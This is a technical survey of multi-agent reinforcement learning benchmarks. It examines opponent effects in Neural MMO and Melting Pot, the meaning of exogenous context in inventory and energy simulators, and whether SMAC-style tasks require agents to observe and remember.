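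In the preliminary round, copies of one policy controlled all 128 agents. For the final, the organisers put nine policies into the same world with 14 agents each, instead of using the teams of eight that the platform's developers had described. An untrained policy controlled the last two agents. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Entry | Preliminary round, only copies of itself | Final, with rival policies |
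|---|---|---|
| Takeru (joint winner) | 17.09% | 25.21% |
| Yao Feng (joint winner) | 16.56% | 24.88% |
| Saidinesh | 10.65% | 12.56% |
| Mori | 8.84% | 10.61% |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14% | 10.07% |
| Organisers' baseline | 5.98% | 6.39% |

Policies scored higher when they faced rivals in the final than they had in the preliminary round. Choe and colleagues explain that strong opponents get in the way. A strong policy is surrounded by 127 equally strong agents in the preliminary round but meets weaker ones in the final. Stronger policies improved more, as this explanation would suggest, with Takeru's completion rate rising by almost half and the baseline's by 7%. The entries' ranking stayed the same, but the preliminary round greatly understated the winners' lead.

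The two rounds also used different maps, four in the preliminary and 256 new ones in the final, so the change may not be due to opponents alone. The winners completed only about a quarter of the tasks, four times as many as the baseline. The tests combined new tasks, maps and opponents, so the totals do not show which caused the most difficulty.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Cooperative agents can become too used to their partners, just as competitive agents can to their opponents. Two agents that train together may settle on a private convention, such as always meeting on the left, that fails with any other partner. Testing only the original pair would not reveal this problem.

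Melting Pot, a benchmark from DeepMind, tests agents with partners and opponents they did not encounter in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) divides each test into two parts. The *substrate* is the physical game, with its map and rules, and agents may train in it without limit. The *background population* is a set of other agents that appear only in the test. The suite has 21 substrates for two to sixteen players, and more than 80 tests. Some of the games are purely competitive, some give all players the same interests, and many mix competition with cooperation.

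The designers create a background population by training agents with special rewards for particular behaviour, and sometimes join several behaviours with a short program. In *Clean Up*, for example, players pick berries, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and one background agent cleans only when others do.

The agents under test are called focal agents, and the main score is their average return:

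score = (1/m) · (sum of the expected returns of the m focal agents)

The average score excludes the background agents. In some tests, most players are focal agents and a few are unfamiliar background agents. In others, a single focal agent joins a group of background agents and must adapt to their behaviour. A third kind of test uses only copies of one focal agent, to check whether the group still functions when everyone behaves alike. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also emphasises mixing familiar and unfamiliar agents without further training.

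Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms for a billion steps per agent. They also trained "prosocial" versions on every game that was not zero-sum. These agents shared their rewards during training, which turned a mixed task into a cooperative one. In *Stag Hunt*, cooperating pays well only if the other player cooperates too. With their training partners, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well there as the ordinary ones. With unfamiliar agents, they scored much closer to random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and agents that did not cooperate exploited them.

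Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones overall, but in *Clean Up* only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random, presumably because cleaning the river takes one player's time and benefits everyone. Sharing rewards can therefore help agents discover cooperation, but it can also leave them open to exploitation. MABIM involves a related choice between training agents on individual profit and training them on the average used as the score.

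A study can use Melting Pot's games without testing agents with strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024), which studies communication between agents that learn a model of their environment, gives every player the sum of all players' rewards in four of the games. It also omits the tests with unfamiliar agents because its subject is cooperative performance. Its results therefore come from fully cooperative tasks with familiar partners, whereas the standard protocol uses the same games as mixed tasks with strangers.

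## What counts as exogenous or changing context

MABIM's claim to be new depends mostly on the contexts column, where it has the only tick. Yang and colleagues explain the column only briefly, as "exogenous state variables", and cite *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) for a formal definition. Readers can use that definition to check both MABIM's tick and the other benchmarks' blanks.

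### Splitting the state in two

Divide the state of a simulator into an outside part x and an inside part s, and let a be the joint action. The outside part is exogenous if the transition probabilities split into two factors:

P(x′, s′ | x, s, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(s′ | x, x′, s, a)

The primes mark values at the next step. The first factor contains neither s nor a, so the agents cannot change how x develops. The second factor can depend on s, a and x, so x can affect everything inside.

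Customer demand is the standard example of exogenous context. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write the next day's stock as s′ = max(s + a − x′, 0), where s is the current stock, a is an order that arrives at once and x′ is demand. With 80 units in stock and a demand of 95, an order of 60 leaves 45 units and an order of 20 leaves 5, but the size of the order does not affect demand.

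Dietterich and colleagues leave x′ out of the second factor. Their version suits a simulator in which the agent sees the day's demand before ordering, while the longer formula also covers one in which the agent sees the demand afterwards.

Several quantities that look exogenous actually depend on the agents' actions. For example, a shop can sell only what it has in stock, so a larger order can raise sales even when demand stays the same. In MABIM's longer supply chains, only the customers' demand is exogenous, because the "demand" at the upper warehouse consists of orders that other agents chose.

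Exogeneity can also be an approximation. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, treat share prices as exogenous for a small investor, though a big enough trade would move them. Their other example is a reservoir, where the operator controls the outflow and the weather controls the inflow. This separation is not quite exact, because evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which can depend on how much water the operator has released. They argue that the error is negligible if the reservoir's walls are nearly vertical and evaporation is small compared with river inflow.

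Some researchers use a narrower definition. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022), exogenous factors also have no effect on the reward, so a learner can ignore them. Demand would not qualify, because profit depends on it.

### Randomness, maps and other learners

The formula is too broad to define the column by itself. Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that any decision process with finitely many states, actions and possible rewards can take this form. This is because all the random outcomes can be drawn in advance. At each step, x lists what would happen next for every combination of state and action, and the simulator looks up the entry for the current one. No action changes the list, so even the coin toss that decides whether an attack hits would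 count as exogenous.

Such a list is highly artificial. With ten states and five actions, it has 50 entries and 10⁵⁰ possible versions. A sensible extra condition is that x persists, meaning that its current value helps predict later ones. Demand with a weekly pattern meets this condition, unlike a fresh coin toss at each step. The condition is optional, though, and Wan and colleagues mostly study outside inputs that are independent from one step to the next.

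In a contextual decision process, the context x is set at the start of each episode and then stays fixed. This satisfies the formula trivially, since x′ = x, but agents never have to follow a change in x during the episode. Procedural generation can supply this kind of context or just a new starting state, and neither makes conditions change later in the episode.

Other learners are a separate source of change. Yang and colleagues mention them alongside the environment as a cause of "non-stationary dynamics", but the other learners' choices are part of the joint action a. Freezing their policies would stop this kind of change, but demand would still change.

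| Feature | Does it change during an episode? | Can agents alter it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer demand in MABIM | Yes | No | Changing exogenous context |
| Recorded times at which vehicles enter a road network | Yes | No, unless drivers react to the signals | Changing exogenous context |
| Queue at a traffic light | Yes | Yes | Inside state |
| Terrain on a Neural MMO map | No | No | Context fixed for the episode |
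| Food on a Neural MMO tile | Yes | Yes, by eating it | Inside state |
| Randomised starting teams, as in SMACv2 | Yes, as units die | Yes, after the start | Starting state |
| Scripted enemy | Yes | Yes, if the script reacts to them | Inside state |

Neural MMO was the closest rival in the 2023 comparison, and on this reading it is fair to leave its entry in the contexts column blank, because its terrain stays fixed and its food and scripted characters respond to what agents do. Forest tiles have a 2.5% chance of growing back, but this is exogenous only in the sense that the random draws could be made in advance.

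### Running every algorithm on the same trace

Because actions do not affect x, researchers can record a sequence of outside inputs, called a trace, and replay it for any policy. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, point out that if the system's internal rules are known, a simulator can then calculate the reward each policy would have received. A recording of the enemy units in SMAC could not be reused this way, because they move differently when the agents do. Fixing the random seed is a weaker substitute for replaying a trace, because once two policies act differently, the simulator may use the same random numbers for different events.

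Replaying a trace removes much of the luck from a comparison. If A and B are the profits of two policies, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is zero when the ordering rules run on separate traces and usually positive when they share traces, since a good month for one rule tends to be a good month for another. If the two profits have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, sharing traces removes 90% of the variance of their difference, so a tenth as many traces give the same precision.

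Testing two options under the same conditions makes their difference less variable only if their results tend to rise and fall together. Sinclair and colleagues illustrate this with two sailing routes, whose durations they expect to be correlated in this way. However, their example has the routes taking 100 and 1 units of time on average in an east wind, and 50 and 51 in a west wind, so the averages move in opposite directions. Judging by the averages alone, testing both routes in the same winds would double the variance of the difference compared with the same number of trips in independently drawn winds, although smaller fluctuations within each wind direction might offset this.

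Outside inputs also add noise during training. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, trained an agent to send incoming jobs to one of two servers. The best policy is to choose the shorter queue, but a burst of large jobs can make a good choice look bad. A standard policy-gradient algorithm compares each result with the average result from the same state. Mao and colleagues instead compared each result with the average for the same state and the same sequence of arrivals. The variance of the policy updates fell by a factor of 50, and the test reward rose by 33%.

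Exogenous context makes learning easier in other respects, so a tick in the column does not necessarily mean a harder benchmark. An agent sees the day's demand whatever it orders, so it need not try out bad orders to learn about demand. Maran and colleagues prove that their method has a tighter bound on regret, the total reward lost while learning compared with the best policy. For a standard method, the bound's leading term grows with √(SₓSₛA), where Sₓ and Sₛ are the numbers of outside and inside states and A is the number of actions. For theirs, it grows with √Sₓ. With 100 inside states and ten actions, the term shrinks by a factor of about 32.

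This result assumes a single decision-maker who already knows the rules for the inside state. Liang and colleagues show that if those rules or the rewards are unknown, an algorithm that never explores can keep losing reward at a constant rate.

### Past traces for training, later ones for testing

Traces are dated, so researchers can train on earlier data and test on later data. Sinclair and colleagues did this with MARO, a simulator from 2020 that replays recorded requests for virtual machines from a Microsoft Azure data centre. They used the first half of the recording for training and tested every method on 50 one-day traces sampled from the second half. With 80 physical machines available, their best method kept about four fewer running than a standard packing rule, while three ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms did slightly worse than the rule.

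They then repeated the experiment on five real clusters, with a single 44-day test trace for each, and acknowledge that they could not account for the randomness of demand here. Testing the algorithms on a shared trace shows precisely which did better on that trace, but gives little evidence of how the result would vary with different demand.

Historical records can also reflect past decisions. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) note that recorded sales understate demand whenever a product was out of stock, and they correct for this using page views. Suppose a product had 1,000 views, 600 of them while it was in stock, and those 600 led to 30 sales. At the same rate, the other 400 would have led to 20 more, so the estimated demand is 50 instead of 30.

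*Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) considers a retailer with stock in several regions. The warehouse that served each past customer depended on where the retailer had placed its stock, so the records show only what happened under the old policy. A simulator for new policies therefore needs a model of how orders would be served if the stock were somewhere else, not just corrected records.

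### MABIM with shifted and noisy demand

Yang and colleagues tested algorithms under changing demand in two ways, both with 200 products and one warehouse. In the first, they shifted average demand in the test data to create patterns absent from the training data. The table shows profit in thousands for five of the seven levels of shift, where level 0 is no shift.

| Method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
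| Base stock, static | 6.29 | 4.60 | 4.94 | 4.56 | 5.48 |
| Base stock, dynamic | 6.32 | 4.20 | 6.26 | 11.28 | 15.85 |
| (s, S), static | 8.18 | 4.54 | 4.54 | −18.66 | −48.52 |
| (s, S), hindsight | 8.81 | 6.01 | 9.74 | 16.31 | 21.72 |
| IPPO | 9.83 | 6.89 | 7.54 | 12.66 | 16.14 |
| QTRAN | 9.07 | 4.46 | 6.88 | 9.24 | 9.68 |

Larger shifts often raised the profit available, so each method is better judged against the hindsight rule. IPPO earned 112% of that rule's profit with no shift and 115% at level 1, then between 74% and 78% at levels 2 to 6. QTRAN fell from 103% to 45%. Dynamic base stock, which keeps recalculating its targets, stayed between 64% and 73% throughout and finished only 2% behind IPPO. The static (s, S) rule was the best practical stocking rule before the shift but made huge losses after it.

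Part of IPPO's resilience may come from how MABIM defines actions. Orders are multiples of recent average demand, so a policy that always chooses "twice the average" orders more when demand rises. The static rules don't adjust this way. But QTRAN has the same actions as IPPO, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

In the second test, Yang and colleagues added random noise to demand in both the training and the test data. IPPO earned more than every method except the hindsight rule at all six noise levels. It earned 6.47 at the lowest level, compared with 5.96 for the next best method, and 12.15 at the highest, compared with 10.48.

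The published noise results probably contain an error, because the hindsight rule's profit at five of the six levels is identical to its profit at the same levels of the shift test. Two different sets of demand data are unlikely to produce the same figures five times, so one set may be a copy of the other. Yang and colleagues plot each algorithm's profit as a share of the hindsight rule's, so those shares are unreliable for the noise test. The error would not affect the order of the algorithms at each level, because the plot divides all their profits by the same number.

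These tests favour IPPO, whereas the scaling tests favoured QTRAN from 1,000 products upwards.

### What gym-invmgmt adds

A newer inventory benchmark, *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026), varies demand more systematically. It compares methods in 22 core scenarios that differ in the shape of the supply network, the pattern of demand, and whether unmet demand is filled later or lost. Demand may be stable or follow a trend with seasonal variation, with or without a sudden shock. Two scenarios replay 30 days of volatile sales from M5, a public Walmart dataset. In the main experiments, a single controller places all the orders for one product, so the results are more relevant to changing context than to learning among many agents.

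Barati and Hu also classify methods by the information they receive, separately from how they work. "Blind" methods must estimate demand from past data, while "informed" methods are given information about the current demand process. Each method's score is its profit as a percentage of the profit earned by an oracle with access to future demand.

| Method | Information | Stable demand | Changing exogenous demand | Demand that reacts to service |
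|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | Informed | 97 | 99 | 89 |
| Stochastic programming | Blind | 92 | 61 | 58 |
| Imitation learning (DAgger) | Blind | 95 | 33 | 59 |
| PPO with a transformer network | Informed | 74 | 77 | 71 |
| Learned correction to a stocking rule | Informed | 87 | 68 | 73 |
| (s, S) rule | Blind | 86 | 51 | 61 |

Stochastic programming considers many possible futures and plans again at every step. Imitation learning copies expert decisions. With stable demand, imitation comes close to the best method and beats PPO by 21 points. When demand changes, it falls 44 points behind PPO. Some of that reversal may be because this version of PPO is informed and the imitator is blind. PPO also trained on demand patterns that changed from episode to episode.

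Methods that can use extra information directly benefit most from it. Across all 22 scenarios, it raised the score of stochastic programming by 29 points and the score of the (s, S) rule by 10. The learned correction gained 15 points, but SAC, another learning algorithm, lost 20, mainly because its informed version trained badly on a simple chain of warehouses. Many of the learned policies come from a single training run for each network shape, so another run might have avoided that failure.

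The shape of the supply network also affects performance. A version of PPO built around the network's connections did well on the default branching network but less well on the simple chain. In a separate test, Barati and Hu trained a policy on the default network and moved it to four new ones without retraining. The policy earned between 41% and 84% of the profit of a simple stocking rule, but often failed to send goods to newly added shops.

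The last column of the table shows what happens when demand is not exogenous. In those scenarios, each step with a stockout multiplies customers' goodwill by 0.90, and each step without one multiplies it by 1.01, within fixed limits. Goodwill takes 11 steps without a stockout to recover from a single stockout. Average demand rises and falls with goodwill, so the agents' orders now affect future demand. The first factor of the formula therefore no longer holds, and two policies no longer face the same demand even if the underlying trace is the same. The oracle is also a less certain reference, because the best plan depends on demand that the plan itself changes.

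### The simulators missing from the table

MABIM's position as the only benchmark with a tick also depends on which others the table includes. Yang and colleagues mention the energy simulator CityLearn and the traffic simulator SUMO in their introduction but leave both out of the table. Several other simulators of practical problems had outside inputs by 2023.

| Simulator | Year | Outside input | Number of decision-makers |
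|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 2021 | Recorded electricity use and solar output | 6, 22 or 38 |
| MARO, data-centre task | 2020 | Recorded requests for virtual machines | 1 in the experiment above |
| MARLIM | 2022 | Product demand fitted to real data | Several, for 50 products |
| OFCOURSE | 2023 | Customer orders arriving over time | Set by the user |

The voltage simulator is the clearest counterexample. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as an open-source environment and modelled the task as a Dec-POMDP. Each agent adjusts the equipment that connects solar panels to the grid, and together the agents try to keep the voltage within safe limits. They affect the voltage, but not the sunshine or customers' demand for electricity. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning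 for Active Voltage Control* (2024) confirms that the data on both come from real-world records. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes networks with 6, 22 and 38 agents. If this simulator had been in the 2023 table, it would have earned a tick for contexts, with more agents than SMAC.

MARLIM's omission is more surprising because it is a multi-agent inventory simulator. Yang and colleagues include it in a second table, which compares inventory benchmarks, and credit it with real data and multiple products. Barati and Hu describe its demand as stationary, meaning its underlying pattern does not change. That demand is still an exogenous input, but it would be a weaker test of changing conditions than MABIM's shifted demand.

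OFCOURSE is too recent for its omission to count as an oversight, since it appeared at NeurIPS in 2023, the year Yang and colleagues submitted MABIM there. *OFCOURSE*, by Zhu, Zhan and colleagues, simulates an online order's journey from purchase to delivery. Each agent manages a route through stages such as packing, storage and transport, and chooses among companies with different prices and delivery times. Orders arrive over time, servers can go offline, and new delivery companies can appear, all of which can be exogenous. Storage prices are not exogenous, because they depend on how much space the agents are using.

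Traffic and rail simulators can pass the same test. Recorded vehicle departures would count, as would train breakdowns that occur independently of the dispatcher's decisions. Outside inputs are also fairly easy to add. In 2018, Mao and colleagues modified standard single-agent robot tasks so that one robot walked in changing wind and another ran across floating tiles. A blank in the column therefore means that the standard version of a testbed lacks such inputs, not necessarily that its software can't support them.

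The 2023 claim holds for these examples only when its conditions are taken together, because none of the multi-agent simulators with a stated size has close to 2,000 agents. City-wide traffic control would be the obvious place to look for one that large, since each junction can be an agent and the vehicles can come from a recorded trace.

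## Whether the tasks require agents to observe and remember

None of the four columns in the 2023 comparison records whether agents have to use their observations. Even in a testbed with many agents, limited sight and a difficult opponent, a team may win by following a plan it fixed in advance.

### Why a fixed sequence can be enough

If a battle always begins with the same units in the same places, and the rules leave nothing to chance, a team that has found a winning series of joint actions can repeat it and win again. Each step brings the same state as in the earlier battle, so observing the battlefield adds no information. Researchers call a policy *open-loop* if it uses only the time step and the agent's identity, and *closed-loop* if it also uses observations. In a fully deterministic task, at least one of the best policies is open-loop.

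Such a plan can still work with a little randomness. If each step has a 1% chance of going differently, a 60-step plan stays exactly on track in 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, of episodes, and some deviations won't matter. Replay can also work in a physical system. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025), an agent learned to control drag in a fluid flow. When the researchers restored matching conditions and replayed the agent's recorded actions without observations, average performance was similar. Flow measurements had still helped the agent discover a good policy, so an agent may need information to learn a behaviour but not to repeat it.

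Limited sight alone does not make observation important. *SMACv2* defines *meaningful partial observability* by three conditions: one agent sees something that matters to a second agent's present or future choice, the second agent doesn't know it, and the second agent can't infer it from its own observations. MPE's Speaker-Listener task meets all three, because only the speaker knows the goal. SMAC mostly does not, because its agents see further than they can shoot and start close to the enemy, so an agent can usually do well by approaching and attacking whatever it sees. A task without randomness can't meet the conditions, because each agent can learn during training what will happen at every step.

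### SMAC with the observations removed

The SMACv2 paper tested this on the original SMAC maps. It used MAPPO and QMIX to train open-loop policies, which received only the time step and the agent's identity, and compared them with policies that also received the normal observations. During training, both versions still had access to the full state of the battle. The paper tested open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved. The table gives examples of the results.

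| Result without observations | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO did as well as with observations | 2 stalkers and 3 zealots a side; 3 stalkers and 5 zealots a side |
| MAPPO won often, but clearly less than with observations | 8 marines v 9; 27 marines v 30 |
| MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well | 2 colossi v 64 zerglings |
| Neither learned a good policy | 5 marines v 6; 6 hydralisks v 8 zealots; 6 zealots v 24 zerglings; 3 stalkers and 5 zealots v 3 stalkers and 6 zealots |

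The last row lists all the maps on which both algorithms failed to learn a good open-loop policy, and there are only four. These failures do not prove that the maps require observation, since a winning sequence of actions may exist that neither algorithm found. An algorithm can miss such a sequence, as in the battle against 64 zerglings, where MAPPO's result alone would have suggested that none could be found.

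The open-loop agents still had some information about the battle, however, because they kept SMAC's list of currently available actions. The list includes an attack only when its target is within range, so the agents could respond when an enemy came close, for example by attacking if possible and otherwise following the plan. The experiment therefore shows that agents can win many SMAC battles with very little information.

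A second test measured how much QMIX's value estimates depend on the observations. The researchers trained QMIX normally, then trained a new network to reproduce its team values while hiding some or all of the features. With all features hidden, the typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of an episode, and about 15% at its peak. The new network had the same design as QMIX's, including a memory, so it could presumably keep track of time even when its input was blank.

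Low error in this test is weaker evidence that a task doesn't require agents to observe than a win without observations. The value of a position depends partly on how much reward is left to earn, which tends to fall as the battle proceeds. The time step can therefore predict the value fairly well without showing which action is best. If two actions differ in value by 2%, an estimate with an 8% error may not show which is better. In the battle of six zealots against 24 zerglings, hiding everything gave an error of only 8%, yet neither algorithm learned to win that battle without observations.

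### Random teams, random positions and hidden enemies

SMACv2 generates a new battle for each episode, which makes a fixed plan much less useful. It has separate scenarios for StarCraft's three races, each with three unit types. Two types each have a 45% chance of filling any place in the team, and a more specialised type has a 10% chance. A team of five can therefore have 21 mixes of units. If the two sides are the same size, they receive the same mix. Agents are tested on new combinations generated with the same probabilities as in training.

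Starting positions in SMACv2 also vary. In some episodes, the agents' units appear at random on one side of the map and the enemy's positions mirror theirs. In others, the agents start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. SMACv2 replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with ones based on each unit's real range in StarCraft II.

The developers trained QMIX, QPLEX (which also splits up a team value), MAPPO and IPPO on 15 scenarios, for 10 million steps with three seeds each. An open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any scenario. The four standard algorithms won roughly half their battles when the sides were equal but very few when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, although MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, so MAPPO gained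 little from access to the full state during training.

Rutherford and colleagues point out that SMACv2 also changed the scripted enemy. In SMAC, enemy units march to a fixed place, which does not work with the new starting positions, so in SMACv2 they pursue the nearest agent anywhere on the map. This change could partly explain the lower win rates. But without random starting positions, MAPPO won close to 100% of the five-unit battles, which suggests that the positions are a major source of difficulty. Less variety in the units also made battles easier, while the new ranges had only a small effect.

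Repeating the value-prediction test on SMACv2 gave larger errors. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the average value.

| Battle | Nothing hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 27 marines v 30 | 4% | 5% |
| SMAC, 6 zealots v 24 zerglings | 4% | 8% |
| SMAC, 6 hydralisks v 8 zealots | 5% | 12% |
| SMAC, 5 marines v 6 | 14% | 21% |
| SMACv2, 5 Protoss units a side | 6% | 18% |
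| SMACv2, 5 Terran units a side | 9% | 24% |
| SMACv2, 5 Zerg units a side | 16% | 33% |

The gap between the two columns matters more than the second column alone, because some battles are hard to predict even with every feature visible. Hiding every feature adds at most 7 points in the SMAC battles and at least 12 in the SMACv2 battles. Among individual features, the enemy's health matters most.

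Random starts require agents to observe, but not necessarily to depend on what a teammate has seen. SMACv2 therefore includes a harder variant, the extended partial observability challenge, in which six agents fight five enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it from then on. When that enemy comes within range of any other agent, that agent has probability p of being able to see it, and otherwise remains unable to. If the agent that first spotted the enemy dies, the next agent to come within range can see the enemy instead. The recommended setting is p = 0, so only one agent at a time can see each enemy, and its teammates have to infer where to aim from that agent's behaviour.

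QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these battles with p = 1 but struggled to reach even modest win rates with p = 0. Setting p to 0.5 helped little. Results for p = 0 and p = 1 were almost the same until the developers removed the list of available actions. This strengthens the doubt about the original open-loop experiment, since the same list can evidently make up for a good deal of what agents cannot see.

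### Agents that settle on a habit

Agents that have trained together may also ignore their observations because they have become predictable to one another. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a small Prediction Game. Each of four agents sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, then chooses an action and predicts what each of the others will choose at the same moment. All four share a reward for correct predictions.

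If every agent repeats a simple pattern, all of them can learn the patterns during training and then play without observing their partners, even though the game seems to require it. To test whether this happened, the researchers trained some agents with no input, not even the time step. They tested networks with memory (recurrent networks) and without it (feed-forward networks), using IPPO and ten seeds. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with scripted ones.

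| Agents | With their training partners | With two scripted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory only | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Neither | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The agents with no input and no memory earned 93% of the best score. Being able to observe did not protect the other agents when their partners changed, because they had also learned to rely on the shared habit. Cross-play and Melting Pot expose the same weakness, but here the researchers could also see that it arose because the agents' actions depended very little on what they observed.

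Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside the scripted partners. Each partner repeated an action for a few steps before moving to the next, and began every episode at a random point in its cycle. Networks with memory now learned to follow the cycles, while networks without memory did worse and agents with no observations failed. The same algorithm and network could therefore learn to observe and remember once the shortcut was gone.

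### Six measures on 37 scenarios

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. The scenarios come from MPE, SMAX, MABrax (the JAX counterpart of MA-MuJoCo), the card game Hanabi, and two versions of Overcooked, a game in which cooks prepare and deliver soup together. The team trained IPPO and MAPPO with and without memory, using ten seeds and settings tuned for each scenario. Agents did not share network parameters.

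They used six diagnostics:

- The *memory–reactive gap* is the return of agents with memory minus that of otherwise matched agents without it.
- *History–action relevance* measures how much an agent's history helps to predict its action, beyond what its current observation already reveals.
- *Observation–action relevance* measures how well the current observation predicts the action.
- *Private information flow* measures how much one agent's history and observation help to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate itself knows.
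- *Action–action coupling* measures whether two agents' simultaneous actions are related in a way that their current observations don't explain.
- *Directed action information* measures whether one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, beyond that other agent's own past.

History–action relevance shows how the calculations work. Let U be the uncertainty about an action, measured in bits, and let A, O and M stand for the action, the current observation and the agent's memory. Then

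relevance = [ U(A | O) − U(A | O, M) ] / U(A | O)

If an agent has two actions and its current observation leaves them equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. If its memory always determines the action, no uncertainty remains and memory's relevance is 1. If its memory only makes one action 75% likely, 0.81 bits remain and the relevance is 0.19. For recurrent MAPPO agents in MPE, memory's relevance was about 0.06 on Simple Reference and 0.10 on Speaker-Listener, so memory explained only a small part of the uncertainty left by the current observation.

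Estimates like these can be above zero even when there is no real relationship. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, repeated the calculation and counted a result only if the original estimate exceeded the average for the shuffled data. They counted a scenario as benefiting from memory only if it also had a statistically significant memory–reactive gap. The table shows how many scenarios in each suite met each criterion. SMAX V1 contains versions of original SMAC maps, and SMAX V2 has random battles in the style of SMACv2.

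| Suite | Memory improves returns | Teammate's information helps predict actions | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MABrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
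| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Total | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory improved returns in 16 of the 37 scenarios, although history was related to agents' actions in all of them. Agents often carry information about the past that brings them no extra reward. A slightly fairer count is 16 of 32, which excludes Overcooked V1 because its agents can observe everything and there is no reason to expect memory to help. The proportion also depends on how many scenarios each suite contributes, since Overcooked V2 has 11 and Hanabi has one.

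MPE, one of the simplest suites, is the only one in which every scenario met all four criteria. In the first of its three tasks, Speaker-Listener, the listener depends on limited messages, and the speaker's past strongly influences its actions. In Simple Spread, agents may benefit from remembering which landmarks the others have been heading for. In Simple Reference, each of two agents knows the other's goal and can send one of ten messages at every step. Because the goal is repeatedly available, history matters less here than in the other two tasks, but memory still improves returns.

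The researchers also added noise to the observations of agents without memory in two of these tasks. Performance fell more in Simple Spread, where actions depend more closely on current observations, than in Simple Reference. This suggests that observation–action relevance measures a real dependence on observations, although only two tasks were tested.

Overcooked is a better check because its second version deliberately hides information from teammates. Private information flow appeared in one of five layouts in the first version and nine of 11 in the second. In SMAX, it appeared in two-thirds of both the original maps and the random ones, so random starts did not obviously make teammates' knowledge more important. This comparison did not include the hidden-enemy challenge, which was supposed to make that knowledge more important.

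The Hanabi result is the most surprising, since players see each other's cards but not their own and have to interpret clues. The researchers' earlier experiments may explain part of it, because the observation there included the whole discard pile, which left the agents less to remember. Tessera and colleagues also found that networks without memory did better in MABrax, probably because the current angles and speeds of a robot's joints mostly determine the best force to apply. With some of the robots, even agents with no observations earned non-trivial returns.

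All the diagnostics describe the behaviour that IPPO and MAPPO learned, which may differ from what a task requires. Another algorithm might benefit from memory in Hanabi or manage without it in SMAX. A negative result can also mean that the recurrent network was harder to train. In one Overcooked V1 layout, memory lowered the median return by 220, although an agent with memory could in principle ignore it. The information measures are biased towards positive results, because a scenario passed if any agent in any training set-up exceeded the average for shuffled data, which can easily happen by chance. Tessera and colleagues therefore advise caution about borderline cases.

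### Why memory helped on the SMAX maps

The SMAX results seem to contradict the open-loop experiment. Many SMAC maps can be won with a fixed sequence of actions, yet agents with memory earned higher returns than agents without it on all nine SMAX versions of the original maps. The table compares the five maps with a clear open-loop result in SMAC.

| Map | SMAC without observations | Gain in return from memory in SMAX |
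|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots a side | As good as with them | 1.24 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots a side | As good as with them | 1.17 |
| 5 marines v 6 | No good policy | 0.36 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots v 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | No good policy | 0.34 |
| 6 hydralisks v 8 zealots | No good policy | 0.17 |

Memory helped most on the maps where agents needed observations least, possibly because a network with memory can learn to count time steps. Agents in the open-loop experiment received the time step, but the SMAX observations that Rutherford and colleagues describe include health, positions, previous actions and weapon cooldowns, not the time step. A network therefore needs memory to tell step 10 from step 30 when the scene looks the same, and to follow a fixed sequence of actions. If this explanation is right, memory would improve the score without helping the agent remember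 anything it had seen.

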